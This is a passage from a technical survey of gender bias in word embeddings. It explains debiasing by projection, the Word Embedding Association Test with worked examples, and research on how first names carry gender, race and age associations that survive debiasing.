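In 2019, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that removing a subspace can be equivalent to training on unbiased text, under strict conditions and a narrow definition of "unbiased". Because of these limits, the theorem only appears to contradict the account above.

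Word2vec and GloVe learn two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector, the second representing the word as context for other words. Training makes the dot product of word vector $w$ and context vector $x_c$ approximate $M_{w,x}$, the entry for $w$ and $x$ in a table of how strongly words co-occur. A word $w$ is unbiased with respect to a set of pairs if $M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in the set. For example, "door" is unbiased with respect to male–female if its entries for "male" and "female" are equal.

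The theorem takes the space spanned by all the differences $x - y$ and removes from every unlisted word its projection on that space. The table rebuilt from the new vectors is then unbiased with respect to the listed pairs. The proof is short:

$$M_{w,x} - M_{w,y} = w \cdot (x_c - y_c) = \lambda\, w \cdot (x - y)$$

After projection, $w$ is at right angles to every $x - y$, so the right-hand side is zero.

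The left-hand equality requires the vectors to reproduce the table exactly, but vectors with a few hundred numbers per word can only approximate it. The other equality requires every context vector to be the same multiple, $\lambda$, of the corresponding word vector. Word2vec may not satisfy this, since Mimno and Thompson found in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* that its word vectors occupy a narrow cone pointing away from the context vectors. The proof allows a negative $\lambda$, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the value of about 1 that Ethayarajh and colleagues assume in their experiments.

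The 2016 method, hard debiasing, breaks two further conditions. It rescales the vectors to length 1 before the projection, but they must keep their original lengths. It also removes only one principal component, but the projection must remove the whole span of the differences between paired words, which can have up to ten dimensions for ten pairs.

Even when every condition is met, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to man–woman may still be biased with respect to policeman–policewoman, because the two differences need not be the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues state that debiasing with an incomplete list does not amount to "erasing all vestiges of gender", and suggest this is one reason words still cluster by gender afterwards. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed all ten of the 2016 differences from a GloVe embedding, a linear classifier could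 still distinguish male-leaning from female-leaning words with 81% accuracy.

Adding every name to the list would not restore the guarantee, because the differences between thousands of paired names would almost certainly span all 300 dimensions. Projecting out those differences would turn every unlisted word into the zero vector, removing all other information along with the gender bias.

### How the direction changes with the pairs

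The theorem assumes that someone has already chosen the pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that the choice hardly matters as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and that using king–queen in place of man–woman would have a negligible effect. When Zhang and colleagues tried that substitution on 320 professions, 91 (28%) switched between leaning male and leaning female.

They also scored every profession against each of the ten definitional pairs separately. Only about a quarter leaned toward the same gender on all ten. By one measure, "surgeon" leans male on the she–he line but female on the woman–man line. The form of a word can also change its lean. By another measure, "surgeon" leans male on the she–he line, while "surgeons" leans female.

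Some of these reversals mean little, since a slight shift can change the sign of a score near zero. But switching pairs also moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation in about two-thirds of cases. Hard debiasing combines ten pairs, which should make its direction steadier than one from any single pair, but this does not make the ten difference vectors parallel.

The ten differences have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, or an angle of 60 degrees. This is high for an embedding, where differences between random words have an average cosine of 0. But if two vectors are 60 degrees apart, removing the direction of one from the other leaves $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 87%, of its length. If ten unit vectors were all 60 degrees apart, their first principal component would cover 55% of their variation, close to the 60% in the 2016 embedding. Neutralising removes only the first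 component, so the rest of the variation remains, even among the listed pairs.

How the words are paired matters, as well as which words are used. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, kept the male and female words of the 2016 list but shuffled the pairs, using embeddings trained on *New York Times* articles. One component dominated with the original pairs and separated male words from female ones, but after the shuffle no component dominated and the separation was less clear. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and found the same general pattern, with some exceptions. With shuffled pairs, gendered words such as "her" also appeared along the second component.

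Gender looks one-dimensional partly because someone has paired "she" with "he" and "mother" with "father", which cancels everything else about the words. First names don't come in such pairs. Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling sets of names made no significant difference, which is consistent with this, although the names they plot are Chinese and Hispanic and the contrast is one of ethnicity rather than gender.

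### Similarity that is only meaning

Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that not every surviving association should be removed. "Engineer" and "car" are both stereotypically associated with "man", but they may be close for reasons that have little to do with gender. "Footballer" and "football" both lean male, but by the 2016 measure gender accounts for only 2% of their similarity. Similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may have many male-leaning neighbours simply because they are other words for scientific work.

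This is a serious objection to measuring bias by clusters or neighbours, because a perfectly fair embedding would still group scientific words together. The objection is much weaker for names. Nothing in the meaning of "John" connects it with engineering, so the association has to come from the people called John and what writers say about them. Some of it may reflect age, class or ethnicity, but hardly any can come from ordinary word meaning, as the link between engineers and cars does.

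Projection can also remove too much. *OSCaR* (2020) warns that projection weakens the link between "pregnant" and words such as "female" and "mother", which a program may need to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested embeddings on analogies that debiasing should preserve, such as boy–girl and nephew–niece. With the best version of hard debiasing, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 27.1% on news and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia.

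How much gender information survives depends largely on which words the method treats. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the extended 2016 list with a rule that neutralises a word only if it lies more along a stereotype direction, built from pairs such as doctor–midwife, than along the gender direction. Both used the same kind of projection. Among strongly gendered analogies, the list preserved 16.5% of the appropriate ones and 80.0% of the biased ones, while the rule preserved 94.9% of the appropriate ones and 36.7% of the biased ones.

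### Information, stereotype and harm

Distinguishing gender information, stereotypes and harm makes these disputes easier to follow. The vector for "Mary" contains gender information if someone can tell from it that Mary is probably a woman. A set of word vectors contains a stereotype if "engineer" is closer to "John" than to "Mary". Harm occurs when software acts on such associations, for example by ranking Mary's CV below John's.

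In the worked example, equalising the names removes the stereotype by making "engineer" equally close to John and Mary, while keeping their opposite gender entries. Neutralising all three words deletes the gender entries but leaves most of the gap between how close "engineer" is to each name. The sign of the context entry also still reveals the names' gender.

Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender information hard debiasing leaves behind is more likely to cause harm than what it removes. They dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and worry more about a program that screens CVs. If past hiring favoured men, the program could learn to reward one male-leaning word and then favour other words with similar vectors, without using "he" or "she". Their experiments show that debiased vectors leave ample opportunity for this, but they did not build such a program or measure its decisions.

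## What tests find in debiased vectors

Researchers have mainly tested debiased vectors for leftover gender information by checking whether words that used to lean toward the same gender still lie close together, and whether men's and women's names still lie near different topics. Gonen and Goldberg ran both tests in 2019 on hard-debiased vectors and gender-neutral GloVe, and found a good deal of gender information with each. The name tests are the most relevant to the gaps in the word lists, but they are weaker evidence because they use sixteen names and a measure with known faults.

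### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. People sort faster when they already associate the paired categories. Most are quicker, for example, when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. WEAT uses the cosine between two word vectors in place of reaction time.

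The words under test, called target words, come in two sets of equal size, $X$ and $Y$. The test compares how close they are to two further sets, $A$ and $B$, which hold attribute words. In its career–family version, $X$ is eight men's names, $Y$ is eight women's names, $A$ is eight career words such as "salary", and $B$ is eight family words such as "wedding". Each target word $w$ gets a score:

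$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A name with a positive score is closer to the career words than to the family words. The test statistic $S$ is the total score of the men's names minus the total score of the women's names. If each set has $n$ names, with average scores $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$, this comes to

$$S = n\,(\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y)$$

The effect size $d$ divides the difference between the two averages by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of all the scores together:

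$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and finds the share of these splits that give a larger $S$ than the original split. A small p-value means that few other splits of the same names produce a gap this large.

Here is a miniature version with two names on each side, two words for each topic and invented cosines.

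| Name | salary | office | home | wedding | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Paul | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Lisa | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Amy | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.10 |

The men's scores add up to 0.24 and the women's to −0.12, so $S$ = 0.36. The averages are 0.12 and −0.06, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.098, so $d$ = 0.18/0.098, or about 1.83. Four names can be split into two pairs in six ways, counting which pair goes first. None of the other five gives an $S$ above 0.36, so the p-value is 0. With so few splits, this result is not conclusive, because the real split would have the highest $S$ one time in six by chance alone. With eight names on each side there are 12,870 splits, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

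If a debiasing method shrinks all four scores to a tenth of their size, $S$ drops to 0.036. But $d$ is still 1.83, because its numerator and denominator shrink together, and the p-value is still 0. Neither $d$ nor the p-value changes when an association weakens by the same proportion for every name.

The effect size $d$ also has a maximum of 2.0, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in a draft of the same paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. With a single word in each target set, $d$ is always 2 or −2, however slightly the two words differ. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises treating WEAT results with caution, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

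### Why one test uses names and the others use "he" and "sister"

Caliskan and colleagues didn't make up their word lists. To stay impartial, they took each list from the psychological study that they were trying to reproduce. Their career–family test copies an online study of about 39,000 people, which represented the sexes by first names:

- John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill
- Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna

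The math–arts test copies an online study of about 28,000 people, which used "male", "man", "boy", "brother", "he", "him", "his" and "son" with their female counterparts. The science–arts test copies a laboratory study of 91 people, whose list was similar but included words such as "uncle" and "grandmother". According to the 2016 draft, the lists for the online studies are short because it is hard to ensure that people pay attention online. One test uses names and the others use gendered words because the original psychology studies did, and nobody designed this difference to compare names with gendered words.

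The 2017 paper reports results for a GloVe embedding trained on web text, and its supplement gives results of the same tests on the word2vec news embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. The p-values are rounded up.

| Test | People | GloVe, web text | word2vec, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names, career–family | $d$ = 0.72 | $d$ = 1.81, p = 0.001 | $d$ = 1.89, p = 0.0001 |
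| Math–arts, male and female terms | $d$ = 0.82 | $d$ = 1.06, p = 0.018 | $d$ = 0.97, p = 0.027 |
| Science–arts, male and female terms | $d$ = 1.47 | $d$ = 1.24, p = 0.01 | $d$ = 1.24, p = 0.01 |

Every result ran in the stereotyped direction, and in both embeddings the name test gave the largest effect of the three, close to the maximum possible. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing WEAT effect sizes with those for people, because WEAT effect sizes depend on how much words vary rather than how much individuals vary. The results therefore don't show that the embeddings are more biased than people.

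They also found that a name's vector reflects how evenly the sexes share the name. For 50 names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Jordan and Pat, they measured how much closer each name's vector was to female terms than to male ones. This difference had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 US census. So before debiasing, an embedding contains information about which sex usually has a name and, approximately, how strongly the name is tied to that sex.

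### Words that leaned together still lie together

Gonen and Goldberg compared hard-debiased vectors with the original news vectors, and gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe) with ordinary GloVe trained on the same text. For most of their experiments, they took the 50,000 most frequent entries and dropped any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation, along with the words on each method's own gendered lists. That left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. Excluding capitalized entries removes nearly all first names, so these experiments concern ordinary words. Gonen and Goldberg labeled each word male or female by its position on the he–she line before debiasing.

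One experiment used k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by closeness without using labels, to split the debiased vectors of the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups. The groups nearly matched the original division into male-leaning and female-leaning words.

Another test used each word's nearest neighbours. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of its neighbours that originally leaned male, and checked how well this share correlated with the word's own original lean. They repeated the comparison for the list of professions used in the 2016 and 2018 debiasing papers.

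The last of these experiments trained a classifier (a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries) on 1,000 of the 5,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly male or female. The classifier then predicted which way each of the other 4,000 had leaned.

| Experiment | News vectors, before and after hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9%, then 92.5% | 100%, then 85.6% |
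| Correlation of neighbours with original lean | 0.741, then 0.686 | 0.773, then 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions | 0.747, then 0.606 | 0.820, then 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25%, then 88.88% | 98.65%, then 96.53% |

Guessing would score 50% on clustering and classification, so most of the gender information is still there. But hard debiasing did remove some of it, as the classifier's error rate rose more than sixfold, from 1.75% to 11.12%. GN-GloVe does better than hard debiasing on the clustering test but worse on the classifier test. This is probably because k-means finds only the broadest differences between words, while a trained classifier can use fainter ones.

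Some of the words counted as biased may not reflect stereotypes. The most female-leaning words include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning include "rookie", "journeyman" and "training camp". The 2016 list of gender-specific words includes "mum" but not "mums", so hard debiasing treated "mums" as neutral, and Gonen and Goldberg counted it as a neutral word with a female bias. A classifier that still labels "mums" as female is detecting the word's meaning rather than a stereotype. "Rookie" and "training camp" are sports terms and would probably be close together even in an embedding with no gender bias.

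The clustering figure also describes only the extremes, 1,000 words that make up less than 4% of the vocabulary tested. These objections apply less to the profession results, because few job titles are gendered by definition. Hard debiasing made a bigger difference for professions, though a correlation of 0.606 is still substantial.

### The name tests

Gonen and Goldberg also ran WEAT, using the full vocabulary to include names. They left the career–family test unchanged. In the math–arts and science–arts tests, they replaced the gendered words with the sixteen names from the career–family test, reasoning that the debiasing methods already handled words such as "girl" and "brother" well.

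After hard debiasing, a neutralised word has exactly the same cosine with both members of an equalised pair. Seven of the eight male–female pairs in each arts test are among the 52 equalised pairs, so they cancel out. The score for a neutralised word like "algebra" is then just the difference between its cosines with "him" and "hers", divided by eight. Gonen and Goldberg would have learned almost nothing about the rest of the vocabulary from the original tests.

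With names, all the associations were significant at the usual 0.05 level:

| Test, with names | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career–family | p = 0 | p = 0.000077 |
| Math–arts | p = 0.00016 | p = 0.00031 |
| Science–arts | p = 0.0467 | p = 0.0064 |

A p-value of exactly 0 is possible because the 2017 formula counts only splits that score higher than the real one. If the program tested all 12,870 splits, the p-values for hard debiasing correspond to 0, 2 and 601 higher-scoring splits.

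The career–family result is good evidence for the earlier account of the geometry. Neutralised career and family words have no component along the gender direction, so the remaining association between names and careers must lie in other directions.

The published figures don't show how strong that association is. Gonen and Goldberg gave p-values for the name tests but no effect sizes and no values from before debiasing. The 2017 supplement provides a baseline from before debiasing for the career–family test, $d$ = 1.89 on the same news embedding, but none for the arts tests with names, because its own arts tests used gendered words. Hard debiasing could have weakened all three associations considerably without changing the p-values much. Hall Maudslay and colleagues later equalised 2,500 pairs of names and reported effect sizes, which showed that the longer list roughly halved the association.

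The science–arts result for hard debiasing is the least reliable. It is barely significant at the 0.05 level and would not be significant after a standard correction for running three tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017. It is also not very independent of the math–arts result, because the two tests use the same names and share seven of their eight arts words.

### Names that a program sorted into groups

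Eight names per side is a small, hand-picked sample. Swinger and colleagues avoided both problems by having a program sort 6,340 first names into twelve groups and then search for the words that went with each group.

The search program sorted the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 topics, such as food, sports or occupations. Within each topic, it picked the three words most strongly associated with each group of names. To judge whether an association was more than chance, it rotated all the ordinary words at random relative to the names 10,000 times and repeated the selection after each rotation. Unlike WEAT's own permutation test, this method accounts for the program having selected the strongest associations.

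The program found 235 significant associations in the untreated news embedding. For the twelve topics with the strongest results, Swinger and colleagues asked crowdworkers which group of names society would stereotypically link with each set of words. The workers' most common answer matched the program's in 72% of cases, and they rated 35% of the associations offensive.

The program still grouped names by gender when run on the hard-debiased vectors. One group, which included Denise, Audrey and Glenna, was 99% female, and another, which included Brian, Ernie and Wayne, was 95% male. The words it associated with Denise's group still included "registered nurse" and "nurse practitioner", but also "professor emeritus".

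Debiasing changed the groups considerably, though. According to Swinger and colleagues' figures for each group, four of the twelve original groups, with 37% of the names, were at least 95% one sex. After debiasing, there were two such groups, with 16% of the names. Some names regrouped by ethnicity instead. Latisha and Takiyah had been in a largely female group, and Marlon and Demetrius in a largely male one. After debiasing, one group was 49% Black and 49% female, and it included Shaneka and Laquanda as well as Tavon and Dondre.

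There were also fewer significant associations after debiasing. Brian's group had none in any topic shown, while its nearest equivalent before debiasing, the group with Keith and Stan, had been linked with words such as "pitchman" and "fatherhood". These are single runs with an arbitrary choice of twelve groups, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. Still, the results suggest that neutralising removes a fair part of what separates men's names from women's, which Gonen and Goldberg's p-values could not have shown.

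Swinger and colleagues also considered deleting names altogether, but found that the associations they had located through names also connected ordinary words with each other. In the untreated news embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A mention of college sports in a job application could therefore suggest the applicant's sex or race even without a name. Of 2,713 combinations of this kind, 99% lined up in the same direction as the names. A high figure was likely because the program had chosen all these words for their closeness to the same groups of names, but the result still shows that the pattern does not depend on names being present.

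### What else a name carries

A difference between eight men's names and eight women's names may not be due to gender alone, because names also differ in frequency and in the race, age and class associated with them.

Other tests in the 2017 paper use names for this purpose. In GloVe, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. *What's in a Name?* (2019) found that vectors for the names of people in online biographies clustered by race as well as gender, even when each vector combined a first and a last name. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) describes names as "masked carriers of age". Names can also suggest class. Researchers who translated WEAT into Spanish kept "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class.

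The sixteen names in the career–family test avoid some of this, since all are common in English and none is distinctively African American, but the men's and women's names are not well matched in other ways. Five of the men's names are short forms (Mike, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill), while Kate is the only obvious short form among the women's. "Bill" can also mean a draft law or a demand for payment, and "Diana" in news text probably refers mostly to Princess Diana. It is hard to say how much these differences affect the result, but an association between men's names and "management" could partly reflect an association between informal names and business reporting.

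Rare words have less reliable vectors, so Caliskan and colleagues had to discard some names that hardly occurred in their text. When they moved from web text to the smaller news corpus, the race effect fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the effect for young and old people's names fell from 1.21 to −0.08. The career–family result hardly changed, which is some evidence that it is reliable.

One remedy for short word lists is to use longer ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* reran WEAT-style tests with larger sets of attribute words from LIWC, a published collection of word lists. It found no clear difference between men's and women's names in their closeness to positive and negative emotion words, so the separation of the names by topic does not seem to reflect general approval or disapproval. Another remedy is resampling. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition*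 (2025) recalculates its WEAT-style scores many times with words drawn at random from each list, because such scores are known to depend on which words are in the list. Gonen and Goldberg reported no such check. The permutation test cannot replace it, because it reshuffles the same sixteen names and does not measure how the result would change with another sixteen.

Replacing the gender words with names also changes what the test measures. A math–arts test with "he" and "sister" measures the link between mathematics and words that mean male or female, while one with "John" and "Amy" measures a link with particular people and everything written about them. Names suit an inquiry into what the word lists miss, but the 2019 results for the arts tests cannot be used with the 2017 results as a before-and-after comparison.

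Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made the opposite change in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They replaced the names in the career–family test with general gender words, because the sentences in one of their applications contained no proper names. They called the substitution small, but it would be large for hard-debiased vectors, since most of the gender words would cancel out and the names would not. Neither team measured the effect of its change.

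### Distortions in the vector space

Cosines are easiest to interpret when vectors spread out evenly in all directions. In many embeddings the vectors bunch together, so even unrelated words have high cosines. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested how much this affects WEAT. They ran the ten tests from 2017 on seven models before and after whitening, which rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. Of the 70 results, 22 changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse.

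Distortion was worst in models that compute a new vector for each context. In GPT-2, an early language model, the average cosine between random vectors was 0.997, and whitening reversed the math–arts result, from −0.58 to 0.69. In the word2vec news embedding, that average was 0.059. After whitening, the career–family test with names changed little, from 1.89 to 1.81, but the math–arts and science–arts tests, with their usual gendered words, lost significance.

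The name test is the most robust of WEAT's three gender tests in word2vec, the embedding that matters most here. The failure of the other two is harder to interpret, because whitening should help most where vectors bunch together badly, and word2vec's hardly do. Whitening slightly improved the news vectors on one of three standard similarity benchmarks and slightly worsened them on the other two, so the corrected scores are not obviously better. Ono and colleagues did not test debiased vectors either. A borderline result like the p-value of 0.0467 for science and arts could easily fall on either side of the significance threshold.

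### Whether the scores predict what software does

Gonen and Goldberg warned that the gender information left in debiased vectors could lead to discrimination, for example in a program that screens CVs. WEAT scores would be useful evidence of this risk if they correlated with bias in real applications.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether the WEAT scores of word embeddings track bias in the programs that use them. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings (fastText also uses the letter sequences inside words), then made each one more or less biased, either by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They used each version in a program for coreference resolution or hate speech detection in English or Spanish, and compared the embedding's WEAT score with the gap in the program's accuracy between groups.

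WEAT scores showed a moderate positive correlation overall with application bias only for coreference with word2vec. Coreference with fastText showed none. Hate speech detection in English showed no overall relationship, and in Spanish it showed no positive overall correlation for either gender or migrants. Some narrower combinations gave negative correlations, meaning a better WEAT score went with a more biased program. The paper concludes that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing and should test applications directly.

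That conclusion applies to hard debiasing only by extension, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately left out methods that remove a gender direction. They expected such methods to change WEAT scores without changing what applications do, since Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these methods leave a word's neighbours largely in place. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' coreference experiment, hard debiasing had roughly halved the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, so it did change the application's behaviour in at least that task. Because WEAT scores and application behaviour don't generally correlate, neither a significant nor a clean result on a name test after debiasing establishes whether software will treat John and Amy differently.

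In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) accept that earlier measures taken inside a language model predicted its output poorly, but they suspect this was because those measures used absolute associations. They instead give the model a target word in a neutral sentence and measure how likely each attribute word is to come next, compared with all the other attribute words in the test. By this measure, all ten WEAT associations, including the one between names and careers, appeared in each of three models that generate text.

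To see whether the measure predicted behaviour, Hodel and colleagues asked one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to rate how pleasant 398 words were. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with the scores from inside the model, a much better result than those from earlier measures. But the words were mostly non-social, so they have yet to show that the measure predicts how a model treats people with different names.

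Researchers still use WEAT on current systems, sometimes with more modest claims. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it to test how two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, represent job advertisements. Advertisements written in assertive, ambitious language were relatively closer to male terms, and those in caring, cooperative language to female terms. The paper's main experiments test how chat models behave in recruitment. Because the chat models are different from the two embedding models, the paper treats the WEAT scores as indirect support and not as an explanation of the chat models' behaviour.

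## Using names to find the gender direction

The word lists leave names out, but names can also supply the direction that a debiasing method removes. Sunipa Dev and Jeff Phillips proposed this in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019). They ranked words by how far each lay along a gender direction built from ten word pairs, and many of the most gendered words were names. So they built a second direction from names alone, using a method that doesn't require the names to be paired.

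### Averages instead of pairs

Dev and Phillips used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, with 300 numbers for each of 100,000 words. They picked ten common women's names (Mary, Victoria, Carolina, Maria, Anne, Kelly, Marie, Anna, Sarah and Jane) and ten common men's names (John, William, George, Liam, Andrew, Michael, Louis, Tony, Scott and Jackson). With $s_i$ for the women's vectors and $m_i$ for the men's, the direction is

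$$v = \frac{s-m}{\|s-m\|}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i, \qquad m = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} m_i$$

They had started by pairing the names at random, but John and Mary are not opposites in the way that "he" and "she" are. Averaging makes the pairing irrelevant, because the ten differences average to $s - m$ however you match the names. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two lists don't need to be the same length. *DebIE* (2021) describes a related method that compares words across the two lists and takes the main direction of all the differences.

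Subtracting one average from the other also cancels whatever names have in common. In *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, Sedoc and Ungar (2019) used language models that compute a new vector for each context. Without subtracting averages, they looked for the direction of greatest variation among the vectors for "man", "woman", "John" and "Mary". That direction separated the two names from the two ordinary words, rather than male from female.

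The method then projects the name direction $v$ out of every word vector, as neutralising does but without the rescaling. It has no list of exempt words and no equalising step, so "he" and "she" lose their components along $v$ just as "nurse" does.

The name direction has a dot product of 0.809 with the word-pair direction, so the angle between them is 36 degrees. The two directions are close for a space of 300 dimensions, but they are not interchangeable. Removing the word-pair component from the name direction leaves the name direction with $\sqrt{1-0.809^2}$, or 59%, of its length.

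### The Embedding Coherence Test

To measure the effect without crowdworkers, Dev and Phillips devised the Embedding Coherence Test. It averages the vectors of a set of male words and, separately, of a set of female words. It then ranks the occupations from the 2016 debiasing paper by their closeness to each average and compares the two rankings with Spearman's coefficient:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

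Here $n$ is the number of occupations and $d_i$ is the difference between an occupation's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. Suppose the male ranking of four occupations is engineer, doctor, teacher, nurse, and the female ranking is the same except that doctor comes before engineer. The ranks of engineer and doctor each differ by one, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

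One version of the test uses gendered word pairs and another uses names. The table also gives effect sizes on the career–family WEAT, where 0 means no association.

| Treatment | Coherence, word pairs | Coherence, names | WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.832 | 1.623 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.917 | 0.968 | 1.221 |
| Projection by word pairs | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.233 |
| Projection by names | 0.943 | 0.999 | 1.219 |

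The score of 0.999 is weak evidence of debiasing because the test uses the same names that built the direction. Projection removes everything parallel to $s - m$, so the average of the ten women's names becomes identical to the average of the ten men's names. Every occupation is then equally close to both averages, and a test using those names must score 1. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge this for any direction built by averaging the words in the test. The score of 0.996 for word pairs has a similar advantage, since the same pairs built the direction.

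Scores on the kind of word not used to build the direction are more informative. Projection by names raised coherence for word pairs from 0.798 to 0.943, more than hard debiasing did. Coherence for names rose from 0.832 to 0.935 with projection by word pairs, less than with hard debiasing. In a similar check, Rathore and colleagues built a direction from names and tested it on other gendered words, and coherence rose from 0.773 to 0.912. A direction built from names therefore also works on words that were not used to build it, though much less completely than one would expect from the score of 0.999.

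The test compares only the order of occupations, so even a perfect score would not rule out a bias that put every occupation closer to men by the same amount. It also compares averages, so it can miss differences between individual names. "Engineer" can be equally close to the average man's name and the average woman's name but still closer to John than to Mary, if other names offset the difference.

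Projection by names did less well on WEAT, where it cut the effect size by a quarter, about as much as hard debiasing did. It had a clearer advantage in preserving the rest of the embedding. On a standard word-similarity test, the score fell from 0.637 to 0.629 after projection by names and to 0.537 after hard debiasing. The larger drop may depend on the embedding or the implementation, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such loss in the news vectors.

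### Swapping gendered words in the text

Dev and Phillips also tried to remove the bias before training. They used a list of 75 word pairs that included he–she, king–queen and waiter–waitress but no first names. They randomly replaced listed words in the Wikipedia text with their partners, so "he was a doctor" might become "she was a doctor", and then trained new vectors on the altered text.

| Chance of swapping each listed word | Coherence, word pairs | Coherence, names | WEAT |
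|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.798 | 0.832 | 1.623 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.714 | 1.164 |
| 75% | 0.984 | 0.662 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.683 | 0.587 | 1.03 |

At 50%, "he" and "she" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors have similar neighbours and the word-pair score is nearly perfect. But names like John and Mary are not randomised. The text around John still describes the careers, sports and families of men called John, and the vectors reflect this. Randomising 75 pairs therefore does not stop names from being linked with different occupations.

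The WEAT column supports this reading. Swapping every word like "he" or "she" with its partner should reverse the sign of the score on a test built on those words. The score stayed at 1.03, which suggests that the test used names and that names kept much of their association with career or family after a complete swap.

It is less clear why coherence for names fell. Dev and Phillips point out that swapping does not touch names, which explains why coherence did not improve but not why it got steadily worse. The published swap list also pairs "him" with "her" but has no entry for "his", so the program presumably turned "her book" into "him book" and left "his book" unchanged. Some of the gender information that survived in names could have come from "his", which is a very common word. Later work swapped names as well as gendered words.

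### Race, ethnicity and age

The case for using names is stronger for race and age than for gender, because English has no equivalent of he–she for either. Parents in different groups and generations do, however, choose different names. Dev and Phillips subtracted averages in the same way to find directions between European American and African American names, between European American and Hispanic names, and between names popular early in the twentieth century and more recent ones.

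The words nearest the Hispanic direction included "latino" and "hispanic", which suggests that the direction captured something real. They also included "drugs" and "illegal". Slang terms for African Americans were close to the African American direction.

To test the projection, they built each direction from half of the names and ran WEAT on the other half, using positive and negative words. They averaged the results over three such splits.

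| Names compared | WEAT before | WEAT after |
|---|---|---|
| European American and African American | 1.803 | 0.425 |
| European American and Hispanic | 1.461 | 0.480 |
| Young and old | 0.915 | 0.704 |

The effect size fell by 76% for African American names and by 67% for Hispanic names. These results are better evidence than the 0.999 for gender, because no name was used for both building and testing a direction within a split. However, there were only twelve names per group, so each direction was built from about six names from each group.

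The age result is much weaker, which may be partly because of the lists. The "young" list includes Taylor, Jamie and Arthur, and Arthur was already common a century ago. Names are also only a loose sign of age, since parents keep reviving old ones.

### What else a name direction contains

Each race list has eight men's names and four women's names, so subtracting one average from the other cancels most of the gender difference. The gender lists lack this kind of balance. To find a gender direction, the men's and women's lists would need to match in age, ethnicity and anything else that names indicate.

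Dev and Phillips's lists of men's and women's names don't match well in ethnicity or age. Maria and Carolina are common in Spanish-speaking families, and no name on the men's list is comparable. Liam and Jackson are fashionable names for boys born this century, while Mary, Anne and Jane peaked in popularity long before. Averaging ten names reduces the effect of each name's peculiarities, but a difference that runs through a whole list stays in the direction. Projection then removes some information about age and ethnicity along with gender.

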